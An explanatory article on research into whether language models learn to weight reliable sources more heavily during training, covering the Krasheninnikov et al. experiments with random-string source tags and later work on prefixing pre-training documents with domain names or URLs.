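A person who keeps finding mistakes in a newspaper gradually stops believing it. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) tested whether models can do something similar while they learn from text.

Researchers trained a model on statements that gave made-up names to famous people, such as that "xyz" means Cleopatra. Each statement began with one of two random strings of letters, which stood for two sources. Other training examples were questions about the made-up names, with answers. The answers always agreed with the first source's statements and never with the second's. For example, the first source said that xyz means Cleopatra, so the answer to what xyz did was "Queen".

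The researchers then trained the model on new statements from both sources, without any questions, so nothing in the new text showed which source to believe. Afterwards, the model's answers about the new names relied more on the first source's statements than on the second's. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it was greater in larger models. Both sources were identified only by random letters, so the model had learned their track records from the earlier examples rather than relying on their fame.

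It is less clear that the model learned to trust the reliable source. Some of the new statements came from a third source, a string the model had never seen. When the researchers asked directly who a made-up name referred to, the model did better with this unknown source than with the reliable one. The first stage may therefore have made the model rely less on both familiar sources, and least on the unreliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues couldn't explain this result, and it reversed when the model trained on all the text at once.

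The model also seems to have kept no usable record of its sources. In the main version of the experiment, the researchers couldn't tell from the model's internal activity which source had introduced a name. The model had absorbed more from one source than from the other, but it probably wasn't recalling the source and weighing its reliability when it answered. It therefore couldn't discount what it had learned from the reliable source if that source later turned out to be wrong.

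These experiments used small models and artificial text. Real sources are also right about some subjects and wrong about others, which one label can't express. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) calls this a core limitation of giving each source a single rating.

Developers have tried labelling real training text by origin, mostly to make training more efficient. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) puts the website's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of pre-training, and leaves it out for the last 10% so that the model also works without it. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) compared several kinds of label and found that models learned faster to predict text when each document began with its web address.

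Labels can also hurt performance. In experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with labels were worse at inferring the kind of text from a short prompt. With longer prompts, they did about as well as models trained without labels.

A domain name at the top of each document could let a model learn which websites tend to be right, much as it learned from the random strings. But the model might learn only what text from each website sounds like, and that alone would improve its predictions. To tell these apart, researchers could add invented facts to the training text under the names of reliable and unreliable websites, then ask the trained model about them without naming any website.
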